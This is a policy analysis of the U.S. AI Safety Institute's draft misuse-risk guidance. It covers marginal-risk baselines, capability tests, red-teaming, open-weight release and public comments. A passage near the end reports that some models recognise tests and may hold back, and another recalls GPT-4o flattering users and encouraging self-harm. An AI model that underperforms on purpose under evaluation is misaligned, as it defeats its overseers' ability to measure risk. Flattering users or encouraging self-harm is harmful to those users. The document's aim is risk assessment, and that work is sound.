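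*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the frog that supposedly fails to notice slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to the moving baseline most strongly for open-weight models. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

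*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the two choices "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that companies' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they mean. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that if one company weakened its safeguards, many others that measure themselves against it might do the same at once.

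A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described companies as having no shared baseline.

A developer could avoid some of the confusion by reporting the risk against both baselines. AISI did not ask for this, and the records it suggests for Practice 1.3 include a risk assessment for each threat profile but do not specifically include the baseline the developer used.

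### From forecast to red team

A developer makes its first estimate before training by forecasting the new model's abilities from a proxy. In the second draft, AISI recommends proxies that many people have used and studied, because they provide the most evidence about real misuse. It also suggests that if a less capable model already poses some risk, the developer should make testing for that risk a priority.

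The proxy is useful again once the new model exists. A test score means little by itself, but it is reassuring if an older model with a similar score has been widely used for a year and people have rarely managed to misuse it. The first draft went further by letting developers rely on the older model's results to assess the new one if the two performed similarly across a broad range of tests, unless the comparison was inconclusive or suggested significant risk.

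The chemical and biological appendix recommends such comparisons especially to organizations with limited resources. In its example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people enough help to make a virus. The developer of model B finds that B scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. This inference is weak because model A may be far more capable than an attacker needs, in which case B could score much lower and still be dangerous. The inference would be stronger if A had proved harmless and B scored no higher.

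The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat profile. AISI suggests considering attackers' existing tools, the physical obstacles they face, how many people might attempt the attack, what motivates them and how well society could defend itself.

Testing replaces some of these guesses with measurements. To save money, a developer can begin with automated tests that are easier than the real misuse. If the model fails them, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. A model that passes the easy tests may still not be dangerous, because an ability it shows on a simple benchmark may disappear under realistic conditions.

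A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. AISI therefore tells developers to improve the model's instructions, connect it to useful software or train it further for the test. They should also allow for attackers who have more time or money than the testers. AISI also tells developers to keep test questions out of the training data, since the model may otherwise have memorized the answers.

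Finally, a red team tries to get past the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If it has less time or expertise than the attackers in the threat profile, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or dividing a hard task into parts. The developer also works out how much access the team needs to succeed, from ordinary API use to possession of the weights.

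### What a test can show

Appendix C of the second draft sorts tests by setting. The simplest tests score a model's answers to fixed questions. In others, the model can use tools such as a code interpreter, carry out a task on a computer, talk with people or guide someone through physical laboratory work. Developers can simulate physical experiments that would be too expensive to run.

Some tests measure what a model can do alone, while an uplift study compares how well people perform with and without the model's help. AISI considers uplift studies the only way to get a directly meaningful result for tasks that people and models cannot easily divide between them.

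The appendix also classifies tests by how closely they resemble the misuse in question:

| Relation to the misuse | Example | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorized attempt to break into a real computer system | Roughly how well the model would perform in a real attack |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless substance that resembles a dangerous one | Nearly as much, with less danger from the test itself |
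| Subtask | Helping a novice with one difficult step of a longer procedure | Failure suggests that the model would also fail at the whole task |
| Similar capabilities | Helping with ordinary work in a biology laboratory | Rough evidence, useful where a large error is acceptable |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Failure suggests that harder tasks are out of reach |

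Only tests that closely represent real misuse can support an absolute estimate of harm. Other tests are better for comparing a model with another model or with people. A comparison with an older model can be enough to judge marginal risk, provided the developer knows how dangerous that model proved to be.

### Worked example: automating part of a cyberattack

Cyberattacks are common, and many organizations publish figures on what they cost. In Appendix E of the second draft, AISI suggests that a developer first estimate the harm that one type of attack does now, including indirect losses and spending on defense, and then estimate how much the model would increase that harm.

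A model could add risk by letting each attacker attempt more attacks in the same time (automation), making each attempt more likely to succeed (which AISI calls "attainment"), or letting more people carry out attacks (accessibility). These effects multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the success rate each rose by 10%, there would be about 33% more successful attacks.

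AISI illustrates automation with a task that takes up 20% of the average attacker's time. If a model does this task, each attack takes 80% as long as before, and the attacker can fit in 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If nothing else changes, total harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is the increase of 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of attack that costs $8 billion a year, that would be $2 billion a year.

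More generally, if a model automates a fraction *f* of the work, each attacker can attempt 1/(1 − *f*) times as many attacks, and the added risk is *f*/(1 − *f*) times the baseline. Small errors in estimating *f* matter more when *f* is large. Automating 90% of the work would allow ten times as many attacks, and 95% would allow twenty times as many.

The arithmetic assumes that attackers spend all the time they save on further attacks, and that those attacks do as much harm on average as the earlier ones. AISI warns that real effects are unlikely to be linear. Each new target may be harder to break into than the last, so 25% more attempts could cause less than 25% more harm. But easier attacks may attract more attackers, so the harm could rise by more than 25%. AISI asks developers to work out whether such effects raise or lower the harm and correct for them, or to estimate the harm with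 a model that includes them.

For rare but very costly attacks, AISI suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If an attack would cost $10 billion and a model raises its annual probability from 1% to 1.5%, the marginal risk is $50 million a year. Developers can base the probabilities on past attacks or on the combined estimates of independent experts.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows similar steps, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. However, its baseline is the risk without any language models, whereas AISI's method starts from current losses. As criminals use AI more, those losses will increasingly include harm that AI has already added. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, according to the 2025 paper.

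Cyber skills are relatively easy to test directly. Developers can test a model on software with known flaws or on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practicing attacks. They can also use puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI considers these puzzles useful for comparing models, but they are smaller than real software and their designers made sure they can be solved, so a model's score does not directly show how many real systems it could break into.

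### Chemical and biological misuse

Chemical and biological attacks are much rarer, so there is little history to use in estimating a baseline. In Appendix D of the second draft, AISI relies more on experts' judgments about who might attempt an attack and the obstacles they face. A developer mainly needs detailed threat profiles if its model might give malicious actors more help than they can already get. Otherwise, a comparison with a proxy model is usually enough.

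The appendix separates governments, which may have expert staff and specialized facilities, from other actors, such as an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A model's marginal effect can differ greatly among these actors. An actor that is already likely to succeed gains less from a model, so AISI suggests paying particular attention to how models might help less sophisticated people.

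An attacker faces three types of barrier. Technical barriers are gaps in knowledge and laboratory skill, and models may help most with these. Operational barriers include a lack of money, equipment or facilities. A model cannot supply a laboratory, though it might help someone plan around not having one. Motivational barriers include fear of being identified and the belief that the project is too difficult. A model could weaken that belief by making a complicated process look manageable.

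AISI recommends combining several types of test. Developers can use large sets of questions, ask the model for help with specific tasks or have specialists examine its answers. Uplift studies generally provide more reliable evidence about real-world capabilities because they measure what people achieve with the model's help. Some involve only computer work, some follow an attack on paper from idea to release, and the most demanding take place in a laboratory, where developers can use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

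A study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect as well as to detect one. If two of ten people complete a task without a model and four of ten complete it with one, the model could have had no effect or a large one. AISI also recommends testing participants' skills at the start instead of relying on what they report, preventing the two groups from sharing information, and giving laboratory participants time for several attempts. Analysts should look closely at the best performers, since a few people may gain a lot from a model even if the average gain is small.

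Two 2024 studies, one by Mouton and colleagues and the other by Patwardhan and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues, who cited both studies, added that information might not be the main barrier to such an attack.

The appendix then sorts capabilities into three classes so that developers can match safeguards to them:

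- "Mixed dual-use" capabilities, such as summarizing scientific literature, have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. A developer might check users' identities and monitor their activity.
- "High-impact dual-use" capabilities, such as laboratory assistance, may call for stricter checks on users and closer monitoring.
- "Predominantly harmful" capabilities, such as helping someone evade biosecurity controls, have few or no legitimate uses. A developer might restrict access to them very tightly.

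### Which measurement problems remain?

AISI acknowledged in both drafts that these methods were immature. Developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and many lack the specialist knowledge to assess weapons risks. They also cannot fully imitate attackers, because doing so may be dangerous, unethical or beyond their resources. Even a well-designed test covers only part of the chain of events that leads to harm.

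Testing for cyberattacks has since improved. In January 2025, AISI noted a shortage of tests that simulated whole networks and complete attacks. By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) could use one cyber range as a main indicator of risk. It found no single biological test that could serve that purpose, so a developer still has to combine evidence from several partial tests.

Cheap biological tests have become less useful for showing that a leading model is safe. AISI had already warned in Appendix D that the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than the real misuse, though it made an exception for design tasks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, leading models now score about 52% on a virology test on which experts score about 22%. On one biological design task, the model Mythos did better than three-quarters of the human participants. A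 developer whose model gets such scores has to move on to the expensive tests, though the scores do not show how much a novice could achieve in a laboratory.

Some models can recognize when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes an uplift study may give less help than it could. Neither draft lists this newer problem among its challenges. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises it as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. AISI's method treats poor performance as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided that testers tried hard enough to bring it out. If the model might have held back, the developer also needs evidence that it did not.

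## What did the first draft expect of developers who publish weights?

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute gave open-weight developers the same seven objectives as everyone else. It didn't write a separate section for them, and it addressed published weights in only a handful of clauses, including a glossary entry and an endnote. None of these clauses barred publication, but they left most of the work of managing misuse to be done beforehand, because many of the controls a developer would normally use after release stop working once people have their own copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues that because open-weight releases are irreversible, every action before release is "all the more important."

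### Deciding whether to publish

Under Objective 5, developers should increase access to a model only when its misuse risks are "adequately managed," which means at least within the organization's own risk tolerance. This condition applied to both of AISI's examples of increasing access, offering a model through an API and releasing its weights. A company that had safely hosted a model for a year would still have had to decide again whether the risks were adequately managed before publishing the weights, because publication would further increase access.

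Under Practice 5.1, the developer works out what level of access a malicious person could get from each proposed release and how this would affect the risk. Sharing weights limits monitoring and response, so a developer could not count on those measures to reduce the risk of an open release. A model could therefore fail the test as an open release even if it would pass with its weights kept private.

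The developer also records which safeguards it expects to reduce the risk of each release. The list would usually be shorter for an open release. In an endnote, AISI warned that when an attacker has the weights, "a range of other safeguards become less effective," particularly limits on who can use the model and misuse detection systems. Under Practice 5.2, the developer needs evidence that a safeguard works, which it could not provide for a filter on its own servers because downloaded copies run without it.

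AISI's reasoning in Practice 5.3 supports a larger margin of safety when a developer publishes weights, though AISI did not ask for one. Attackers keep learning after any release, and only the developer of a hosted model can keep changing the safeguards they face. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion explicitly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and recommend more conservative capability limits for open-weight models.

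Appendix B, a table of example safeguards, includes considering when it is appropriate to make weights widely available, but gives no criteria. According to the endnote, developers should weigh limits on access against the benefits of openness for innovation and research, including safety research, and keeping weights private helps only if the developer can prevent theft.

Most of the other safeguards in the table assume that the developer controls access. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, counted 14 examples and judged nine of them fully incompatible with open-source AI. Nine seems somewhat high, because it appears to include expanding access gradually and limiting which employees can reach the weights, both of which a developer could do before publishing.

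### Testing what an attacker could do with the weights

Practice 4.1 recommends that developers assess what an attacker could achieve with the model's weights and other tools. This applies to hosted models too, since someone might steal the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power could attempt such misuse on the day of release.

OpenAI ran tests of this kind on gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues trained one version, which could browse the web, on tasks related to creating biological threats. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They trained another version to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

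According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk. An internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach that level even with OpenAI's own advanced training tools.

This result is good evidence about the attacks OpenAI tried, but someone might invent better ones later. Even this much testing was unusual. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

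The red-teaming in Practice 4.2 finds the lowest level of access at which an attack succeeds, so its results can help a developer choose between hosting a model and publishing its weights. If the red team fails through the API but succeeds with the weights, the safeguards may be good enough for a hosted model but not for an open one.

The developer should also state how long it expects the red team's results to remain valid, allowing for new ways around the safeguards that may become public in that time. A company that hosts a model can set a period of six months, then test again and improve the safeguards. Published weights remain available indefinitely, so the results would need to hold for as long as the model remained useful to attackers.

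### Monitoring and responding after publication

In Practice 6.1, AISI asked developers to monitor distribution channels for misuse "where possible." The glossary's definition of distribution channels includes the public release of weights, so the practice applied to open-weight developers too. But AISI recognized that people who run a model independently can avoid direct monitoring. In that case, it told developers to consider other ways to spot patterns of malicious behavior that the model made possible.

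Some of the ordinary recommendations could still help. For instance, a developer could ask a website that distributes its model to watch for misuse and share what it finds. The draft also suggested that developers keep a summary of how they monitor each channel, so a company that followed this advice would have had to write down what it was doing about published weights, even if it was doing very little.

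Practice 6.2 covers how developers respond to misuse. Its examples, restricting access to the model and strengthening its safeguards, don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. When a developer cannot effectively reduce access, AISI asked it to plan how cases of misuse would inform its later decisions about development and release. If criminals used a published model for fraud, the developer might try to prevent future harm by filtering the training data of its next model differently or by hosting that model instead of publishing its weights.

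AISI's source for the incident response advice, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), also excludes open-source models from its framework. The paper describes five types of response: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses and shutting the model down. It describes these restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

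Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from one website. The GPT-4o problem was an accident, but a developer would also need to be able to withdraw a model that was being misused.

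A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Honest businesses may well install the update, but someone using the old version to cause harm has no reason to.

### Worked example: hosting or publishing the same model

Suppose a company is training a 70-billion-parameter model that is good at finding software flaws, and is deciding whether to host the model or publish its weights. The table shows how each objective in the first draft would apply to the company.

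| Objective | If the company hosts the model | If the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | It forecasts capabilities and lists threats | The same, with more attention to people who might retrain the model |
| 2. Plan | It sets a risk threshold and can improve safeguards later | It sets a threshold in the same way, but safeguards must be ready by release day |
| 3. Prevent theft | It protects the weights for as long as theft would be dangerous | It protects them until publication |
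| 4. Measure risk | It tests use through the API, and possession of the weights in case of theft | Tests with the weights become the main evidence |
| 5. Decide on release | It can count on filters, identity checks and monitoring | It can count only on protections that remain in downloaded copies |
| 6. Monitor and respond | It can scan requests, close accounts and withdraw the model | It cannot see private use or withdraw copies, but can collect reports and change its next model |
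| 7. Be transparent | It reports on its tests, its safeguards and any misuse it finds | It does the same, but may hear of less misuse, and its advice to other developers matters more |

Security still matters to a company that intends to publish its weights. If someone stole them before testing was complete and posted them online, the company would lose its chance to modify or cancel the release.

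Several practices under Objective 6 would still work after the company published the weights. The company could protect employees who report problems, pay researchers who find flaws and promise not to sue them. Researchers would have less need for special access to a version with fewer safeguards, since they could try to remove the safeguards from their own copies.

Suppose the company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model leads to a serious cyberattack that would not otherwise have happened. It wants a safety margin of half a percentage point, so its estimate must be no higher than 0.5%. After testing, it estimates the risk at 0.2% a year if it hosts the model and 0.6% if it publishes the weights. It could therefore host the model but not publish the weights, because 0.6% is within its tolerance but leaves a margin of only 0.4 percentage points.

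The margin is there in case the estimate is wrong. Six months after release, someone might discover a technique that raises the risk to 3% a year, whether the company hosts the model or has published its weights. If the company hosts the model and blocks the technique within a month, the added risk is (3 − 0.2)/12, or about 0.23 percentage points. If it has published the weights, the added risk is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 percentage points for every year that attackers continue to find the model useful. Better defenses or newer models could shorten that period, but the company could not end it alone. If the company's monitoring missed the technique, the risk would stay high for a hosted model too.

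The company doesn't have to give up on publishing. Under Practice 5.3, it could test for longer to get a more reliable estimate, add protections during training or begin with a more limited release. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, began with a limited release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

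Hosting a model before releasing its weights can show a developer how people try to misuse it, but users of a restricted service may behave differently from people with their own copies. Casper and colleagues note that a company planning an open release might therefore let customers fine-tune the hosted model without restricting their training data. This would give more realistic evidence of misuse, though it would also allow some of that misuse.

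### What did the draft leave unspecified?

AISI did not say what the "other mechanisms" for monitoring published weights might be. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a report AISI cited elsewhere in the draft, suggests that developers follow public forums and social media, set up channels for reporting misuse and put identifying "fingerprints" in their models. Websites that run models for their users can monitor that use directly. But Partnership on AI warned that monitoring may be infeasible when people run a model on their own machines, and that determined attackers may be able to remove the fingerprints.

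Researchers have since suggested other indirect signs. Tse and colleagues propose looking at how people misuse similar hosted models and tracking modified versions that appear on public websites. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which concerns sexual abuse imagery, adds who downloads a model and what its shared outputs look like. A developer can ask for contact details before a download, but this only records who obtained the model. The paper treats which signs predict malicious use as an open problem. AISI could have listed more options in 2024, as it did in the second draft, but it had no proven method to recommend.

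The draft was also vague about the risk estimate that the decision to publish depends on. GovAI pointed out in its comments that AISI had not defined "risk threshold" or "risk tolerance" or explained how to estimate risk. These gaps affected all developers, but a company that hosts its model can correct a bad estimate after release.

AISI also did not explain how to weigh the benefits of openness. Practice 2.1 told developers to consider a model's benefits when setting their risk thresholds, and let them change a threshold if the expected benefits increased. In the example above, a company that placed a high value on open research could have set its limit at 2% instead of 1% and published the same model with the same test results, and both companies would have been following the draft.

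## Did the first draft burden open release?

Developers who publish weights would have had more trouble following the first draft's recommendations than developers who host their models. Much of the difference arose because nobody can recall a downloaded model, which AISI could not change, but AISI also gave open developers little advice on what to do instead. In letters to AISI in August and September 2024, groups that favor open models objected that the draft would discourage publication. Other groups wanted firmer guidance, and two of them, MIRI and GovAI, asked AISI to recommend that developers keep some powerful models closed.

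### What NTIA recommended on open weights

Many of the objections relied on another Commerce Department document. On July 30, 2024, four days after the first draft came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The 2023 executive order had required the department to study the risks and benefits of open weights, separately from the work it assigned to NIST.

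NTIA found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time," a recommendation the AI Alliance quoted to AISI. NTIA said the government should instead collect evidence about specific risks, evaluate it and stay ready to act.

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024), written for a technology policy think tank, quoted at length NTIA's account of the benefits of open weights. According to NTIA, open weights let smaller organizations take part in AI research, reduce a few large developers' control over the market, and let people use a model without sharing their data with another company. NTIA also acknowledged that open weights could harm national security, safety, privacy and civil rights.

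To weigh these effects, NTIA used marginal risk, the comparison with existing alternatives that AISI would later adopt by name, and applied the same comparison to benefits. In its comments, ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, listed NTIA's three conditions for counting a risk or benefit:

1. Its size must differ between open and closed models.
2. It must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models or for technologies that do not use AI.
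3. It must come from future models, over and above what already released models bring.

A new open-weight model that writes convincing scam emails would not meet the first condition if criminals could get equally good emails from hosted models, or the third if older open-weight models wrote them just as well. A model that found software flaws no earlier tool could find might meet all three, provided hosted versions had working safeguards. NTIA acknowledged that such risks and benefits were difficult to assess with the evidence it had.

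Jung overstated the conflict between NTIA and AISI by calling their positions "irreconcilable." NTIA was advising the government on whether to restrict publication, while AISI was advising developers on whether to publish. A government can leave that decision to developers and still suggest that they make it carefully. NTIA also wanted someone to manage the risks of both open and closed models, though not necessarily by the same means. The agencies did differ in emphasis, with NTIA weighing benefits throughout and AISI mentioning them only occasionally.

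### Practices that depend on controlling access

The AI Alliance complained that Objectives 5 and 6 contained practices for developers who could withdraw a model, monitor its use or moderate its behavior after release. It argued that open models are valuable largely because no one has that kind of central control. Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, similarly objected that AISI had written mainly about online services, whereas most AI research and development happens on models that people build together, distribute freely and run on their own machines.

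Some of the suggested safeguards were impossible for open-weight models. Jung identified two in Appendix B: limiting use to lower-risk people and settings, and returning to an earlier version after discovering misuse. But AISI offered these as examples, asked for monitoring only "where possible," and did not tell developers to keep their weights private.

The complaints about the theft objective were weaker. ICLE warned that blanket measures against theft, together with limits on access to weights, could effectively shut down many open projects. But AISI had already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse. The AI Alliance asked for a smaller change, a clear statement that the objective concerned proprietary models and did not imply that models should be closed.

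The Alliance also went through the seven objectives and suggested how AISI could adapt each one:

| Objective | The AI Alliance's concern | Its proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | Open developers cannot foresee every misuse | AISI should name the risks that matter most |
| 2. Plan | Plans should suit models that many people develop and change | Each developer should concentrate on the risks it is best placed to reduce |
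| 3. Prevent theft | The objective might imply that models should be closed | Limit it to proprietary models with a significant risk of theft |
| 4. Measure risk | Developers lack a method | AISI should provide a framework for measurement |
| 5. Decide on release | Developers cannot control how others modify a model | Red-team and fine-tune it first, and give later users guides and safety tools |
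| 6. Monitor and respond | The practices discourage wide distribution | Collect reports of harmful outputs, offer bug bounties and keep fixing problems |
| 7. Be transparent | Open developers may not hear about misuse | Let developers choose among methods, and set up ways for people to report problems |

These proposals are practical, and AISI had already recommended some of them, including red-teaming and bounties. But most of the post-release measures depend on cooperative users, and someone who retrains a model to write malware will not report its harmful outputs to the developer.

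Jung wanted AISI to write separate guidance for open and closed models. That would have made it easier to see which practices applied, but a company still deciding whether to release its model openly would not have known which document to follow. His second choice, a single document that marked which practices applied to each kind of release, would have avoided this problem.

Mozilla instead suggested a scale of access that would list the risks of each level, from using a chat window, to training the model, to seeing its weights, to downloading a copy. AISI already distinguished ordinary API use, fine-tuning and possession of the weights, but a more detailed scale could have helped developers find a form of release between hosting a model and giving it to everyone.

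The Frontier Model Forum (2024) recommended that developers evaluate both the model and the complete system, which often includes protections such as extra instructions that the software adds to each request. Results for the complete system show what most users of a hosted service can do, but results for the model alone matter more when the weights are published.

### Did AISI treat all models alike?

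SIIA (2024), whose members include nearly 400 information and software companies, complained that the draft presumed "a degree of uniformity" among dual-use foundation models, which it thought made misuse look easier to foresee than it was. Its main example was openness. SIIA described a range from fully closed models, through hosted access and fine-tuning, to models whose weights, training data and code are available, and said that the right safeguards depended on where a model fell. It had earlier suggested to NTIA that developers could release models in stages or use licenses to restrict who received the weights and how they used them. But a license is more likely to influence a business than a criminal, so it would not replace a technical safeguard against serious misuse.

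SIIA also listed differences in architecture, training methods, applications and computing requirements, but gave no example of how a particular practice should change with any of them. That makes this part of its complaint harder to assess. The case for distinguishing models by openness is much clearer, because openness determines whether a developer can carry out some practices.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wanted AISI to tailor its guidance to open and closed models. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it made three other proposals:

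- distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots;
- address systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to others;
- include a mechanism for reporting misuse after release.

The first proposal would help developers of open models decide what to test. Before release, developers can check whether a model gives dangerous help with chemistry, but they may know much less about the harm a chatbot could do in products that other companies have not yet designed.

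GovAI, a nonprofit research organization based in Oxford, agreed that AISI should not treat every developer the same way. Its researchers wanted the demands on a developer to depend on its models' risks and benefits and on its ability to carry out costly practices. They also wanted different treatment for open developers, but this included some additional precautions as well as recognition of the benefits of openness.

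### Responsibility for what other people do

Some commenters objected that AISI made the original developer responsible for too much. The AI Alliance pointed out that the same ability can be harmless in one product and sensitive in another, as when a model summarizes a restaurant's lunch menu or threats from a terrorist organization. A company that adapts a model for a particular purpose knows more about that purpose than the original developer. The Alliance said that requiring the original developer to manage every such use would force it to "micromanage" independent businesses.

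ICLE made the argument in legal terms, using the idea of a "least-cost avoider," the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. It wanted courts to decide responsibility case by case, according to how much control each party had. AISI's draft proposed voluntary practices and no rules about who should pay for harm, but ICLE described it as appearing to recommend a broad liability framework for developers.

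The idea of a least-cost avoider supports sharing responsibility when a business builds a product on an open model, because the business can add filters, check its customers and watch for misuse. It is less helpful when an attacker downloads the weights and runs them privately, with no other company in between to take precautions. The original developer may then be the only company that can make the model itself safer, and it must do so before publication.

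Even some supporters of the draft thought it concentrated too much on developers. In a letter, Stanford researchers agreed with the guidelines overall but asked for similar advice for others in the supply chain (Stanford HAI, 2024). Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recommended more work at the places where attacks happen (Princeton CITP, 2024). For example, a model developer could help social media platforms counter automated propaganda by giving them a tool for recognizing its model's text. To guard against hacking, it could give maintainers of important software early access to the model, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do.

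The Princeton researchers acknowledged that sophisticated propagandists could avoid detection by using open-weight models, but they expected detection tools to catch less capable propagandists. Giving software maintainers early access would work for a model that the developer later publishes, since the maintainers' repairs remain useful after the developer loses control of the weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data looks harmless, so a business that adapts a model could remove protections without meaning to. CDT and Data & Society (2024), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, wanted developers to warn businesses about this and provide tools for testing and protecting adapted models, as Meta had done for Llama and Google for Gemma. They asked AISI to add this kind of help to its example safeguards, which would have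 given open developers a useful option that didn't require control over anyone.

### The cost for smaller developers

Mozilla said the practices placed a disproportionate burden on everyone except a handful of very large AI companies. ICLE feared that making open models harder or riskier to share would concentrate power in the few companies able to maintain proprietary ones. The AI Alliance warned that small organizations would struggle with the costs of complying if different governments issued conflicting guidance, but it did not estimate what AISI's own practices would cost.

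The draft probably did burden small organizations, but AISI's definition of a dual-use foundation model limited that burden. The guidance was mainly for organizations that trained models with tens of billions of parameters, so it left out most hobbyists and companies that only adapted someone else's model. University groups and nonprofits that trained models of that size could still have lacked the specialists for a serious study of biological or cyber risk. AISI allowed some cheaper methods, such as relying on test results for a similar older model.

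The definition could nonetheless have affected many developers, judging by GovAI's figures. Its researchers estimated that at least 180 publicly released models had tens of billions of parameters and used self-supervised training, or about 120 if narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences, were excluded. They thought few of these, if any, posed serious risks. But AISI had not explained how dangerous a model had to be to meet the definition, so a cautious company might do expensive work that its model did not need.

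GovAI therefore proposed lighter practices for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the reporting threshold in the executive order. Developers of these models could prepare fewer and less detailed threat profiles and omit the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI called training compute a good but imperfect guide to a model's capabilities.

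This is a better basis for reducing the burden than the organization's size. A dangerous model can do as much harm when a small laboratory publishes it as when a large company does, so a small developer with a dangerous model needs help with testing more than an exemption.

Shared tests could provide some of that help. Stanford HAI wanted developers to publish the code, data and other materials outsiders would need to repeat their safety evaluations. Its letter cited the May 2024 edition of a company transparency index, in which only three of 14 major developers had evaluations of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum warned against publishing everything, because test details might help attackers or end up in later models' training data and spoil the tests. It suggested releasing some questions and keeping others hidden. Small developers could have learned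 from the public questions, but they would still have needed someone else to run the hidden ones.

### Baselines and benefits

The AI Alliance, Jung and Princeton CITP all thought AISI had paid too little attention to marginal risk. Jung went furthest, saying AISI had ignored it, but he conceded that two practices used something like it by having developers compare a new model with existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum found a clearer example in Practice 1.2's comparison with attackers' other tools, and asked AISI only to confirm that this meant marginal risk.

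The Princeton researchers identified a real gap in Objective 5. AISI told developers to compare a model's misuse risk with their own tolerance, but did not say whether that risk meant all the harm people might do with the model or only the harm it added. The researchers wanted the added harm, or marginal risk, to guide the release decision. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will use a model in a serious attack, but in most of those cases the attacker would have succeeded anyway with older tools. If the model adds only 0.2 percentage points, a developer with a tolerance of 1% could publish it if only the added risk counts, but not if the full 2% does.

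Princeton CITP also pointed out that older models can become a source of new danger. People can make an older model more capable by building it into an agent, software that lets it take a series of actions, or by spending more computing power on each task. If such improvements already make older models about as dangerous as a new one, delaying the new model's release achieves less. In that case, the researchers preferred to strengthen society's defenses.

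The same fact is also a reason for caution about open weights, because people can keep improving a published model after its developer finishes testing it. Stanford HAI advised treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its letter cited a study in which changing only the format of a prompt altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Still, the Stanford researchers did not conclude that developers should avoid publishing weights.

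Critics also objected to how the draft treated benefits. Jung incorrectly claimed that AISI mentioned weighing them only once, in a note on the last page; Practice 2.1 also asked developers to consider them. CDT and Data & Society noted that the draft mentioned benefits in several places, but they worried that developers would set a risk limit before they knew how useful or dangerous a model was, and then refuse to publish a model whose benefits clearly outweighed a risk that nobody could remove.

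The two groups thought this mattered especially for open weights, where some safeguards do not work but the benefits may be large. They wanted developers to revisit their risk tolerance as they learned more. They also asked that developers document how they weighed risks, benefits and costs, since a company might exaggerate the benefits to justify a release.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) also wanted AISI to explain the advantages and limitations of openness. Its main concerns were privacy and bias, which it said attackers could exploit. Adding these subjects to the guidance would have given all developers more work, whether or not they published their weights.

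### Could voluntary advice become a requirement?

The guidance was voluntary, so an open developer could have ignored any practice that did not fit. But SIIA warned AISI that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, citing Colorado's new AI law. Regulators might later require practices that AISI had meant as suggestions, including some that developers did not yet know how to carry out.

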